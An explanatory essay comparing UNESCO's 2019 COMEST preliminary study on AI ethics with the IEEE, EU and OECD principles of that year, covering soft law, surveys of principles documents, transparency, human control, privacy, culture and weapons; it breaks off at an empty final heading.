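# UNESCO's 2019 COMEST study on AI ethics compared with the OECD, EU and IEEE principles

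## Four bodies and a rush of AI principles, 2016 to 2019

The *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is a report of 26 February 2019 by COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. COMEST is a panel of independent experts that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The study covers the ethical questions that AI raises in UNESCO's fields and recommends that UNESCO write an international standard. Within three months, three other bodies published AI principles. An initiative of the engineers' association IEEE released *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition* in March. An expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy, adopted a Recommendation on Artificial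 Intelligence on 22 May.

### Principles documents and soft law

All four are principles documents, which list ethical principles for building or using AI and usually have no legal force or penalty for ignoring them. A company can write one for its own engineers, a trade union for employers, or a government for everybody. A typical entry is a sentence or a paragraph on a principle such as fairness.

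When states or organisations agree to follow such a text, it counts as soft law, meaning rules that no court enforces. UNESCO's well-defined form of soft law is the recommendation, which, as *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* (2020) explains, needs no ratification. The General Conference of member states adopts it and invites those states to apply it as their constitutions allow, then report on what they have done, generally every four years. Any pressure on states comes from the reporting. Soft law is still the normal form for international texts on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examined 13 documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and August 2025, and only the EU's AI Act is a regulation.

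Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, attribute the surge in principles documents after 2016, which they call an "AI ethics boom", to the growth of the industry. As investment and use rose, so did worry about privacy, surveillance and discrimination. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, are more suspicious. They grant that people needed guidance, but add that the issuers had a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities. They also report the criticism that companies use soft principles to recast a social problem as a technical one, or to avoid regulation. Both accounts are probably right, and nobody can separate them by counting documents. Of the 84 texts that Jobin and colleagues collected, the issuers wrote 24 for their own staff, members or sector. Those texts could be sincere attempts to set internal rules, or attempts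 to look self-regulating to lawmakers.

Many organisations had published AI principles before 2019. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. In 2018 the human rights groups Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, and the Université de Montréal issued the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI. Google and the software company SAP released principles the same year. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard lawyer who later set out to compare these texts, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she felt she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day".

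Researchers began comparing AI principles documents soon after the first ones appeared. In *AI4People* (November 2018), Floridi, Cowls and colleagues looked for common ground among six earlier sets of principles. The six sets contained 47 principles in total, by the count in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), and Floridi and colleagues reduced these to five: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. Floridi and colleagues also proposed the five as a set of their own, so later surveys count *AI4People* as another principles document.

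### Who wrote the four texts

COMEST, which dates from 1998, had already written a report on a related subject, the ethics of robotics, in 2017. According to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the Director-General asked it for a study of AI ethics in August 2018, and a COMEST working group wrote one with three outside experts. UNESCO's governing bodies were the first readers of the study, which advised the organisation on what to do next. UNESCO's rules require a preliminary study before member states decide on a new standard, and COMEST's text was the technical basis for that decision.

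The IEEE report came from further outside government. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems worked through committees with several hundred participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They wrote for people who design AI systems as well as for policymakers. The IEEE initiative and COMEST both say in their texts that they do not speak for their parent bodies.

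The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 independent members in June 2018 to draft the EU guidelines. Because the Commission proposes EU law, advice to it can become legislation more directly than advice to an engineers' association. The guidelines were voluntary, though, and did not bind even the Commission.

Only the OECD text had government backing when it was published. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the work began with an expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy then turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other parts of the organisation and sent the draft to the OECD Council, where ministers adopted it. Forty-two countries signed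 up at first, the 36 OECD members and six others. The Recommendation is soft law, but the Council instructed the committee to monitor what countries do with it and to report back after five years.

In its 2019 paper, UNESCO named the Council of Europe, the European Commission, IEEE, the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization as bodies already working on AI and ethics. It argued that another text was still worthwhile because its membership allowed it to bring developed and developing countries together. The member states on its Executive Board agreed, but they also asked for a report on other organisations' work to avoid duplicating it.

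### Who could read what

The drafting dates make it unlikely that the IEEE, the EU group and the OECD drew on COMEST, although the order of publication suggests they could have. The table below combines information from the OECD background note, the UNESCO paper and the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) with the publication dates of the final texts.

| Date | Step |
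|---|---|
| 2017 | The IEEE initiative publishes its second draft; COMEST publishes its robotics report |
| May 2018 | The OECD committee agrees to form an expert group |
| June 2018 | The European Commission appoints its expert group |
| August 2018 | UNESCO's Director-General asks COMEST for a study |
| September and November 2018 | The OECD experts meet twice in Paris |
| 18 December 2018 | The EU group publishes a draft for comment |
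| January 2019 | The OECD experts meet at MIT |
| 1 February 2019 | The EU consultation closes with over 500 comments |
| February 2019 | The OECD experts hold their fourth and last meeting, in Dubai |
| **26 February 2019** | **COMEST study** |
| 14–15 March 2019 | The OECD committee approves its final draft |
| **March 2019** | **IEEE report** |
| **8 April 2019** | **EU guidelines** |
| April 2019 | UNESCO's Executive Board takes up the COMEST study |
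| **22 May 2019** | **OECD principles** |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say* gives the EU group's original, faster schedule, with comments due by 18 January and final guidelines in March. Even with the delay, the group had a public draft and a full set of comments before COMEST finished, and the OECD experts had held all their meetings. COMEST could read only the EU draft of December 2018, the second IEEE draft and early OECD work.

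UNESCO was an observer at the EU group and a member of the OECD's, so its staff may also have known more than the public did. It is unclear how much of this reached COMEST's working group. Still, where the four texts use the same words, the wording more likely comes from a shared set of earlier documents than from copying between the finished texts.

### The Jobin census

Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published the best survey of these shared principles in September 2019. It is now dated, but it describes the months when the four bodies were writing.

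They first found 27 usable documents through four web pages that collected links to AI ethics texts. Google searches for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" added 28. They found another 17 by following up references in those documents and a final 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. To qualify, a text had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. Of the 84, 88% were released after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies wrote 18.

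Two of the researchers then coded the texts by hand and sorted the ethical passages into eleven principles. The right-hand column gives some of the terms they counted under each.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
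| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first five appear in more than half. Jobin and colleagues warn against reading this as a near-consensus, because they found that issuers who use the same words differ in how they interpret a principle, why they think it matters, which issues or actors they apply it to, and how they want people to carry it out.

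Issuers disagree about who is responsible for AI systems. Some name developers, others designers, "institutions" or industry as a whole, and they also disagree about whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profits tend to ask for audits, while companies tend to offer technical solutions. Principles can also conflict with each other. A developer who wants to remove bias may need larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Few organisations would object to "fairness" as a heading, but disagreements start when somebody has to act on it, and a tally of headings cannot show them.

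The tally also counts some issuers more than once. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, accounts for three of the 84 documents, and the IEEE initiative accounts for two, its second draft and its first edition. Issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents, while no African or South American country produced any, apart from what international organisations wrote. The method may explain part of this imbalance, because the researchers accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. A Brazilian document in Portuguese could not have qualified, which weakens the finding for South America. The language restriction does much less to explain the absence of Africa, where many governments publish in English or French.

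Of the four texts, the census includes the IEEE report and the EU guidelines but not the COMEST study or the OECD principles. It also includes COMEST's 2017 robotics report. Corrêa and colleagues mistakenly list the OECD principles as part of the sample, but the search ended a month before the OECD adopted them. The COMEST study existed before the search ended. UNESCO had announced it in a press release of 6 March 2019, which UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019) reprinted. Perhaps the researchers missed the study because it was an annex to a paper for UNESCO's Executive Board, an unlikely place to look for AI principles.

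In a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena found that nearly half of the soft-law documents they reviewed did not explicitly call for promoting human rights or warn against violating them. That share is surprisingly large given how often values come up in these documents.

### The Harvard comparison and later counts

In January 2020, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, without attempting a census. They found 47 principles, coincidentally the same number as in AI4People's six sets, and grouped them under eight themes. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness and non-discrimination appear in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97% each, and transparency and explainability in 94%. Safety and security appear in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the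 promotion of human values in 69% each.

These figures are higher than those in Jobin's census, especially for privacy (97% here, 56% there). Prominent documents tend to be long and to cover everything, and the two samples differ a good deal, so the higher figures do not show that agreement had grown in the meantime. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) found only 20 documents in both samples. Fjeld's sample includes the OECD principles, the EU guidelines and the IEEE report, but again not the COMEST study.

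Later researchers counted more widely. Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries and read Spanish and Portuguese as well as English, French and German. They object to choosing documents by popularity, as earlier reviewers had done, because a survey of world opinion should include as many viewpoints as possible. Gornet and colleagues started from 730 documents cited in earlier lists and reviews. They kept 436 after removing drafts and texts that they could not open, that were not in English, that were on other subjects or that made no recommendations. The true number is higher, since they left out anything that no earlier list or review had mentioned. Privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety recur in all the reviews they compared, but transparency comes first in some counts and privacy in others.

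## The COMEST study of February 2019

COMEST's working group wrote the study in three parts, on what AI is, which ethical questions it raises in UNESCO's fields, and what kind of standard UNESCO should write. The group called the study an exploration and did not claim it was complete. UNESCO reprinted the whole text in July 2019 for the member states that had to decide on the standard.

### A technology of the mind

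COMEST starts its argument by calling AI a "cognitive technology", since machines now learn and carry out tasks that only people could do before. Algorithms help select the news people read, and AI systems increasingly advise doctors, scientists and judges. UNESCO works on education, science, culture and communication, which all depend on how people think and what they know. COMEST concludes that AI, by its nature, affects all these fields.

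Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology who helped coordinate the study, made the same case with historical examples at a UN conference in Geneva that April. In the transcript, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls AI a "technology of the mind" and compares it to writing and the printing press. He said that writing changed how memory works and that the scientific revolution could not have happened without the printing press.

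The argument that AI is a cognitive technology was convenient for UNESCO, which needed a reason to enter a field where the OECD and the European Commission were already working. It is also rather loose, because it would equally justify a UNESCO standard on pocket calculators. According to COMEST, AI is different partly because of its scale, since a few multinational companies have almost unlimited computing power and data from billions of people, and their products are used in medicine, schools, transport and art.

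COMEST distinguishes two kinds of AI without settling on one definition. "Theoretical" AI uses computer models to answer questions about humans and other living things, while "pragmatic" AI is the engineering of programs that independently do tasks that would otherwise need a person. The cases below come from engineering, but COMEST adds that theoretical questions also have serious ethical implications because they touch on free will and human uniqueness. One such question is whether a machine could have intelligence of the same kind and generality as a human's.

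### Education, science, culture and communication

In education, COMEST expects "lifelong learning" to grow into a model of continuous education, with new kinds of programmes and diplomas. Verbeek said in Geneva that education's role in society becomes less clear if machines take over more and more jobs. COMEST is also concerned about judgement, because people who get answers from an algorithm need to know when to doubt them.

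In the chapter on science, COMEST holds that AI fundamentally challenges the concepts of scientific understanding and explanation, and that this affects how societies apply scientific knowledge. Scientists usually want to know why something happens as well as what will happen next, but machine learning can produce accurate forecasts without explaining causes. A program trained on thousands of patient records might predict who will develop a disease without teaching doctors anything about how it develops. If nobody knows why a forecast works, it is hard to tell when it will stop working, for example in a hospital with different patients. The problem is older than AI, as doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

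COMEST's main cultural concern is diversity. Machine translation could help speakers of a small language read foreign books and find foreign readers. But translation software learns from existing text, and small languages have little of it. If the software works well only between large languages, young speakers of small languages have one more reason to study and publish in a large one. Verbeek named the future of small languages as one of the study's questions.

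COMEST acknowledges that AI is a powerful tool for artists but raises concerns about authorship and pay. Suppose a program trained on a painter's work produces a picture in her style. The painter, the programmer and the person who ran the program could each claim some credit, and it is unclear who should be paid. UNESCO's summary of the study also mentions the "creative value chain", meaning the people and firms who earn a living by bringing a work to its audience. COMEST raised these concerns some three years before image generators came into wide use, and they have become more pressing since.

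The most specific warning about disinformation is in the chapter on peace and security. Software makes it easy to imitate voices, fake images and news, and send the fakes to chosen audiences. COMEST fears this will affect public opinion and also governments, which may misjudge an adversary's intentions once they can no longer trust information. For instance, a fake recording of a general ordering an attack could lead the other side to fire first.

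### Peace, gender, Africa and the environment

COMEST added peace, gender equality, Africa and sustainability as themes that cut across UNESCO's fields. Its reason, which UNESCO later quoted, was UNESCO's "global orientation". On peace, COMEST also lists economic sabotage, attacks on critical infrastructure and interference with radio signals. Within countries, it expects facial recognition and data analysis to change the relationship between a society and the institutions that protect it.

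The study's clearest case is in its chapter on gender. In 2018 Reuters reported that a recruiting tool at Amazon favoured men for technical jobs. COMEST explains that the tool learned this preference from the company's earlier applicants, who were mostly men. It adds that praising such systems as "objective" and "accurate" further hides the discrimination. COMEST recommends collecting data with gender in mind and breaking the figures down by sex. This would help an employer notice the bias, but a record of unfair hiring would still be a poor guide for future hiring.

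Digital assistants are a different problem because their designers choose the bias. Companies usually give female voices to customer-service assistants and male voices to bots for legal and financial work. COMEST argues that this teaches users to think of women as obedient and men as authorities. Better training data would not help, but having more women on the design team might. COMEST notes that women's participation in technology and engineering falls by 40% between graduation and executive level. It also objects to systems that offer only "male" or "female", since these exclude transgender people.

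COMEST's chapter on Africa begins with infrastructure. Many homes lack an internet connection, links between countries are poor, and the electricity supply is unreliable. Mobile phone ownership is growing, including in city slums, but services are expensive. COMEST asks how countries can share AI technology and knowledge according to developing countries' own priorities. A government that followed its own priorities might spend money on power lines before it bought any AI. Participants at a UNESCO forum in Benguérir, Morocco, in December 2018 had named skills, research capacity and local data as other gaps. COMEST also stresses the role of women, who own a third of all businesses in Africa and do most of the farm work. The chapter is only five paragraphs long and mostly treats the continent as one place.

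COMEST discusses the environment under science rather than in a separate chapter, and its proposals ask for an assessment of the whole production cycle of AI and information technology. For a program that forecasts floods, a full account would include not only its benefits but also the mines and factories behind the hardware, the electricity for training and running the program, and the discarded machines. This was an unusual request at the time. Sustainability rarely appeared in Jobin's census, and in 2020 UNESCO told the experts drafting its standard that AI ethics texts tended to neglect the environment.

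### Twelve principles and eight concerns

In paragraph 107 COMEST proposes twelve "generic" principles for a future UNESCO standard.

| Principle | What COMEST asks for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that follows international human rights standards |
| Inclusiveness | No bias, room for diversity, no new digital divide |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life |
| Autonomy | Human control at all times |
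| Explainability | AI that can give some insight into how it works |
| Transparency | Openness about training data |
| Awareness and literacy | Citizens who understand algorithms and the basics of AI |
| Responsibility | Developers and companies that take ethics into account |
| Accountability | Arrangements to settle who answers for AI-driven decisions |
| Democracy | AI that follows democratic principles |
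| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security |
| Sustainability | A balance between benefits and the impact of the full production cycle |

The entries differ in how much they require. Good governance is concrete, since anyone can check whether a government has published a report. Flourishing rules out almost nothing, because companies generally believe their products improve life. Transparency covers only the training data, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Privacy and safety have no entries of their own.

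The terms "responsibility" and "accountability" later caused confusion. UNESCO remarked in its 2020 paper for the drafters that COMEST "somewhat departs from common use" of these words. The paper distinguishes causal responsibility (who or what brought about a result) from liability (who bears the consequences). For example, a hospital might have to pay for a mistake that a software company caused. COMEST uses "responsibility" in a third sense, as a duty to think about ethics while building the system. A developer could fulfil this duty and still cause harm.

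Paragraph 108 adds eight concerns that are specific to UNESCO:

- **Education:** AI literacy, critical thinking, resilience in the labour market, and ethics training for engineers.
- **Science:** responsible use of AI in research and decision-making, with human evaluation and control, and without worsening structural inequalities.
- **Culture:** cultural diversity, inclusion and the flourishing of human experience, with a multilingual approach.
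- **Communication and information:** freedom of expression, universal access to information, good journalism and independent media, without the spread of disinformation.
- **Peace:** AI as a source of knowledge about what drives conflicts, and never outside human control.
- **Africa:** AI as part of national development policies that build on local cultures, values and knowledge.
- **Gender:** no gender bias in algorithms, in training data or in decisions.
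- **Environment:** sustainable development of AI over its whole production cycle, and its use to monitor the environment and to prevent or limit crises.

COMEST mentions in its introduction that Stephen Hawking and others feared AI as an existential threat to humanity because it could take control of much of daily life and society. Neither list addresses that fear directly, though the demand for human control comes closest.

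### Can a person in the loop judge the machine?

The study demands human control of AI under three principles, autonomy, science and peace. The autonomy principle has the strictest wording, requiring human control "at all times". Yet in paragraph 51 COMEST doubts that a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can stop what a system does, can judge the machine's decision.

The doubt is serious. A judge might receive a risk score from a program that has compared thousands of earlier cases. She can formally overrule the score, but to know whether she should, she would need the program's reasons or the time to study those cases herself. Without either, she will probably defer to it or ignore it altogether.

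The explainability principle helps only a little, because having some insight into how a system works is much less than knowing the reasons for a particular decision. COMEST could have removed the tension by making autonomy a condition of use, so that people should not use a system whose output nobody can judge. Such a rule would exclude AI from many of the tasks that make it attractive, and nothing in either list is that strict.

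In 2020, UNESCO took a more workable position. It accepted that constant control may sometimes be impossible, and said the drafters would need to set out the conditions for control and decide who bears the consequences when control fails. This drops the absolute wording but leaves the drafters to decide who should answer for a system that nobody can fully supervise, which is the hardest question.

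### Declaration or Recommendation

UNESCO can issue declarations, recommendations and conventions, which are binding treaties. COMEST compared only declarations and recommendations. It had recently worked on both. It started work on UNESCO's 2017 Declaration on the ethics of climate change and helped revise UNESCO's Recommendation on scientific researchers the same year.

A Declaration would have been one of many statements of AI principles. COMEST names the Montreal, Toronto and Asilomar texts, the EU group's draft and the second IEEE draft. It welcomes them all, but finds a great "heteronomy" in their principles and in how they put values into practice. In philosophy, heteronomy means living under rules set by someone else. COMEST seems to mean heterogeneity, or variety, and UNESCO's Spanish translators kept the original word. COMEST attributes the variety to different definitions of AI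 and different aims, since some issuers wanted to train engineers and others wanted to shape public policy.

COMEST thought that a Declaration could reduce this variety to a few guiding principles, but it feared that member states would agree only on general and abstract principles with no binding force. It also doubted that the text would quickly become an international reference amid a "competition between ethical frameworks", while people had not yet settled how to use the technology.

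A Recommendation would take more time and effort, but COMEST wanted it to contain more than principles. A second part would give states specific proposals for monitoring and regulating AI in UNESCO's fields, and tools for reviewing the ethics of their own policies. States would report on what they had done. Many members of UNESCO's Executive Board also liked the reporting, mainly as a way to exchange knowledge and identify good practice.

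COMEST also used the choice to set UNESCO apart from the OECD. It saw the OECD's priorities as governance and good practice, and offered UNESCO's approach as a "complementary alternative" to a vision of "economic governance", with more attention to culture, education, science and communication. The phrase "complementary alternative" is awkward because a complement adds to something, whereas an alternative replaces it. The claim about culture and education is much easier to defend than the description of the OECD, which is only partly fair. The OECD statement that COMEST quotes covers privacy, safety and accountability as well as the labour market. The WSIS Forum transcript also shows that on Verbeek's panel in Geneva, the OECD's Karine Perset put respect for human rights and fairness first among the principles her organisation was preparing.

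A Recommendation does not bind states either, which weakens the case for choosing it over a Declaration. In the covering paper to the study, UNESCO's Director-General counted this as an advantage, because a non-binding text would be more flexible and better suited to complex ethical questions. The lack of binding force therefore appears in the same document as both an objection to a Declaration and a reason for a Recommendation. A Recommendation can also be just as vague, since states that want abstract principles can negotiate them into either format equally easily.

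COMEST has a point about procedure. Article IV of the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* requires each member state to submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the end of the session that adopted it. The article sets the same duty for conventions but does not mention declarations. After a recommendation is submitted, UNESCO asks the government to report on the results. The government can still decide to do nothing, but a ministry that has to write a report must at least find out what its government is doing with AI, and outsiders can compare the report with the recommendation.

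A non-binding Recommendation may not be enough. At UNESCO's AI conference on 4 March 2019, six days after the date on the study, the UN official Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond criticised the growing preference for non-binding agreements. UP' Magazine reported his warning that not everyone can be expected to behave well. Journalists raised a similar concern when member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021. According to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), UNESCO officials replied that states knew the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction. COMEST's reasoning supports a claim of about that strength. COMEST made a fair procedural case for preferring a Recommendation to a Declaration, but it did not compare either with a convention, which would need a two-thirds majority and would bind the states that ratified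 it.

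## The IEEE, EU and OECD texts of March to May 2019 compared with COMEST's

COMEST drafted its lists as input for a later standard. The three texts that followed were finished documents, and each had a different audience. The IEEE report was mainly for engineers, the EU guidelines for companies that build or buy AI, and the OECD principles for governments.

### What the three texts contain

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is by far the longest, at about 290 pages. It calls the term "AI" vague and uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead, which covers everything from care robots to chatbots. It sets out eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Each has recommendations, mostly for the "creators" who design systems and the "operators" who run them.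 Under effectiveness, for example, creators should measure how well a system works, report the margin of error, and make the results available to users and regulators. A maker of driverless cars should do this for each car and for the whole fleet.

The EU guidelines have three layers. The top layer consists of four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), which the group derived from fundamental rights. The middle layer consists of seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The bottom layer is an assessment list of questions for companies to ask about their own systems.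 A developer can thus go from "prevention of harm" to the robustness requirement, and then to the question of whether the system has a fallback plan.

The OECD text is only a few pages long. Its five principles, which apply to everyone who builds or runs AI, cover well-being, inclusive growth and sustainable development; human-centred values, including fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also recommends that governments invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. Parts of the final text fit COMEST's earlier description of the OECD's vision as "economic governance". In the preamble, ministers hope to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But they also include social justice and internationally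 recognised labour rights among the values that AI developers should respect.

COMEST had attributed the variety among earlier principles partly to differing definitions of AI, and the new texts did not settle on a shared one. The EU group defined AI in a separate document. The OECD countries agreed to define an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, while the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* avoided the term "AI".

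### Thirteen themes side by side

In the table, "principle" means that a theme has its own heading, or shares one, in a text's main lists. These lists are COMEST's twelve principles and eight concerns, the IEEE report's eight principles, the EU guidelines' four principles and seven requirements, and the OECD's five principles and five recommendations. "Mention" means any other appearance of the theme, from a single clause to a whole chapter.

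| Theme | COMEST | IEEE | EU | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Principle | Principle | Mention | Mention |
| Well-being | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle |
| Fairness | Principle | Mention | Principle | Principle |
| Transparency | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle |
| Accountability | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle |
| Human control | Principle | Mention | Principle | Mention |
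| Privacy | Mention | Principle | Principle | Mention |
| Safety | Mention | Mention | Principle | Principle |
| Environment | Principle | Mention | Principle | Principle |
| Culture and language | Principle | Mention | Mention | Absent |
| Peace and weapons | Principle | Mention | Mention | Absent |
| Gender | Principle | Mention | Mention | Mention |
| Poorer countries | Principle | Mention | Mention | Mention |

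Only well-being, transparency and accountability have a heading in all four texts. Fairness has a heading in every text except the IEEE's, which instead includes social fairness in its definition of "ethical".

COMEST has a heading for eleven of the thirteen themes, more than any other text, but this overstates how much broader its coverage is. It has twenty headings to the IEEE's eight, and several themes are in the table because COMEST raised them. Counting headings also understates the attention to rights in the EU guidelines, which treat fundamental rights as the basis of the whole text, and in the OECD principles, which name human rights and privacy in the first lines of the principle on human-centred values. Some of the mentions are very slight. The EU guidelines refer to poorer countries only through the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and the OECD principles do so in a clause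 that includes developing countries among the governments that should co-operate.

### What transparency would give a rejected borrower

Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan application. Under COMEST's transparency principle, the bank would disclose what data it used to train the program. The applicant might learn that few past borrowers came from her district, but she would learn nothing about her own case. COMEST covers explanations of her case under a separate principle, explainability, which calls only for some insight into how the system works.

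Under the IEEE's transparency principle, the basis of an individual decision "should always be discoverable", though not necessarily by the person it affects. The IEEE text calls for different kinds of transparency for users, certifiers, accident investigators, courts and the public. For example, the user of a care robot could press a button to have it explain what it just did, while an accident investigator would need a secure log like the one in an aircraft's flight recorder.

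The OECD principle helps the applicant most, because under it the bank should give her plain information about the factors and logic behind the refusal so that she can challenge it. The EU requirement is the broadest. It covers the data, the system and the business model, calls for explanations suited to the person, and states that people must know when they are dealing with a machine.

The IEEE version is the hardest to meet, as the text partly acknowledges. It says that a complex task "may defy simple explanation" and, under competence, that machine learning may leave no clear record of how a system reached its current state. Without one, the basis of a decision will sometimes be impossible to discover, whatever the principle requires. The OECD avoids the problem by asking only for information that is "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. This is more realistic,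 but it gives a bank some room to argue that its program is too complicated to explain.

The texts also differ on accountability. The IEEE text calls for an "unambiguous rationale" for decisions, which seems close to transparency, but it also proposes registers that would always show who is legally responsible for a system. The EU text emphasises audits and redress. The OECD principle is a single sentence that makes developers and operators accountable according to their roles.

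### How much human control

COMEST demands human control "at all times", and the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* similarly states that systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". Taken literally, either wording would rule out an ordinary spam filter, which deletes messages that no person ever sees.

The EU group addressed this by distinguishing three degrees of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people intervene during the design and monitor the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides whether and when to use it. The group accepted that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but it wanted more testing and stricter governance where people have less oversight. The spam filter would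 need only a human in command, while a program that advises on prison sentences would presumably need a judge in the loop.

The OECD wording on human control is the loosest. Under it, AI developers and operators should put in place safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. Human control is only an example, so a company could choose another safeguard.

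None of this resolves COMEST's doubt about whether a person in the loop can judge the machine's decision. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* raises the same doubt, predicting that operators will become less likely, and perhaps less able, to question algorithms. In response, its competence principle says that creators should specify what an operator needs to know and build in a way to override the system, and that organisations should write down in advance when an operator may have to use it. This is more practical than anything in the other three texts. It would help a nurse who has learned that a monitor gives false alarms with certain patients, but it would help much less where a program is useful precisely because it finds patterns that no operator can check.

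### No principle for privacy or safety

COMEST's study discusses privacy but has no principle for it or for safety. The omission is odd, since both were among the most common principles in the texts of the time. Privacy is a human right, so COMEST's first principle, on human rights, arguably covers it. But human rights law also covers much of democracy and inclusiveness, and COMEST gave those their own principles. It may have left privacy and safety to bodies with more experience of them, though it does not explain the choice.

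The other three texts contain a good deal on privacy. The IEEE text calls digital consent "a misnomer" because most people click through long terms they have not read. It proposes software agents that belong to the individual and decide, case by case, who may process which data and for what purpose. The EU requirement on privacy also covers data quality and who may access the data. The OECD lists privacy among the values to respect and among the risks to manage throughout a system's life.

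On safety, the OECD principle covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and rules out "unreasonable safety risk". The EU group asks for systems that are accurate, reliable and secure. The IEEE report addresses many of the same concerns in its principles on effectiveness, misuse and competence, though it has no safety heading. Its example of misuse is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into repeating offensive remarks.

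A hospital could therefore follow all twelve of COMEST's principles and buy a diagnostic program that is inclusive, explainable and sustainable without asking for evidence that it works. This is the most serious gap in the COMEST study, and any of the other three texts would have helped fill it.

### Recommending a song

The example of music recommendation shows a weakness on the other side. The EU group uses it to explain why ethical demands should depend on the situation, since recommending songs does not raise the same concerns as proposing critical medical treatment. This is hard to dispute, because a bad treatment can kill the patient while a bad song suggestion only wastes a few minutes.

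COMEST treats music recommendation as a matter of cultural diversity. Suppose a streaming service learns from what its users already play, and most of them play songs in English. A singer who records in Welsh gets few recommendations, so she has few listeners and earns little, and the service collects little data that would lead it to recommend her. She may well switch to English for her next album. After ten years there could be less music in Welsh, even though the listeners may be happy and someone reviewing individual recommendations would find no harm to anyone.

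A service that matches tastes closely might also have the opposite effect and find the Welsh singer an audience in Patagonia that no radio station would have given her. COMEST argues that somebody should ask which effect is stronger. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how the company designs the program.

The two views are compatible, because the EU group ranked the concerns by the harm to the person using the system, while COMEST was looking at the effect on a culture. Under the EU requirement on societal well-being, developers should consider social impact, so a conscientious company could still take the Welsh singer into account. It would have to think of her unprompted, though, and might not try if it had just read that music recommendation raises lesser concerns. The OECD principles do not mention culture, so they would give the company even less reason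 to try.

### Weapons and advanced AI

The second IEEE draft, which COMEST had read, contained chapters on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) and superintelligence. The first edition of March 2019 has neither chapter, although these are two of the most disputed subjects in the field. According to the acknowledgements, the IEEE could not include these two chapters, or a third on extended reality, "for timing reasons". The chapters had not completed their review, and the IEEE thought they might appear later. There is no evidence of another motive.

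The OECD principles do not mention weapons. COMEST's concern about peace, that AI should never operate outside human control, is broad enough to cover weapons.

The EU group lists both subjects under "critical concerns", along with identifying and tracking people, covert AI systems that pass for human, and the scoring of citizens. It warns of an uncontrollable arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and supports a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a legally binding position on them. It is much more cautious about the long term, recommending regular assessments of risks that are uncertain but could have a high impact, and noting that many people consider general AI and superintelligence unrealistic. COMEST has no entry for such risks, so none of the four texts has much on them.

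### The dispute over red lines

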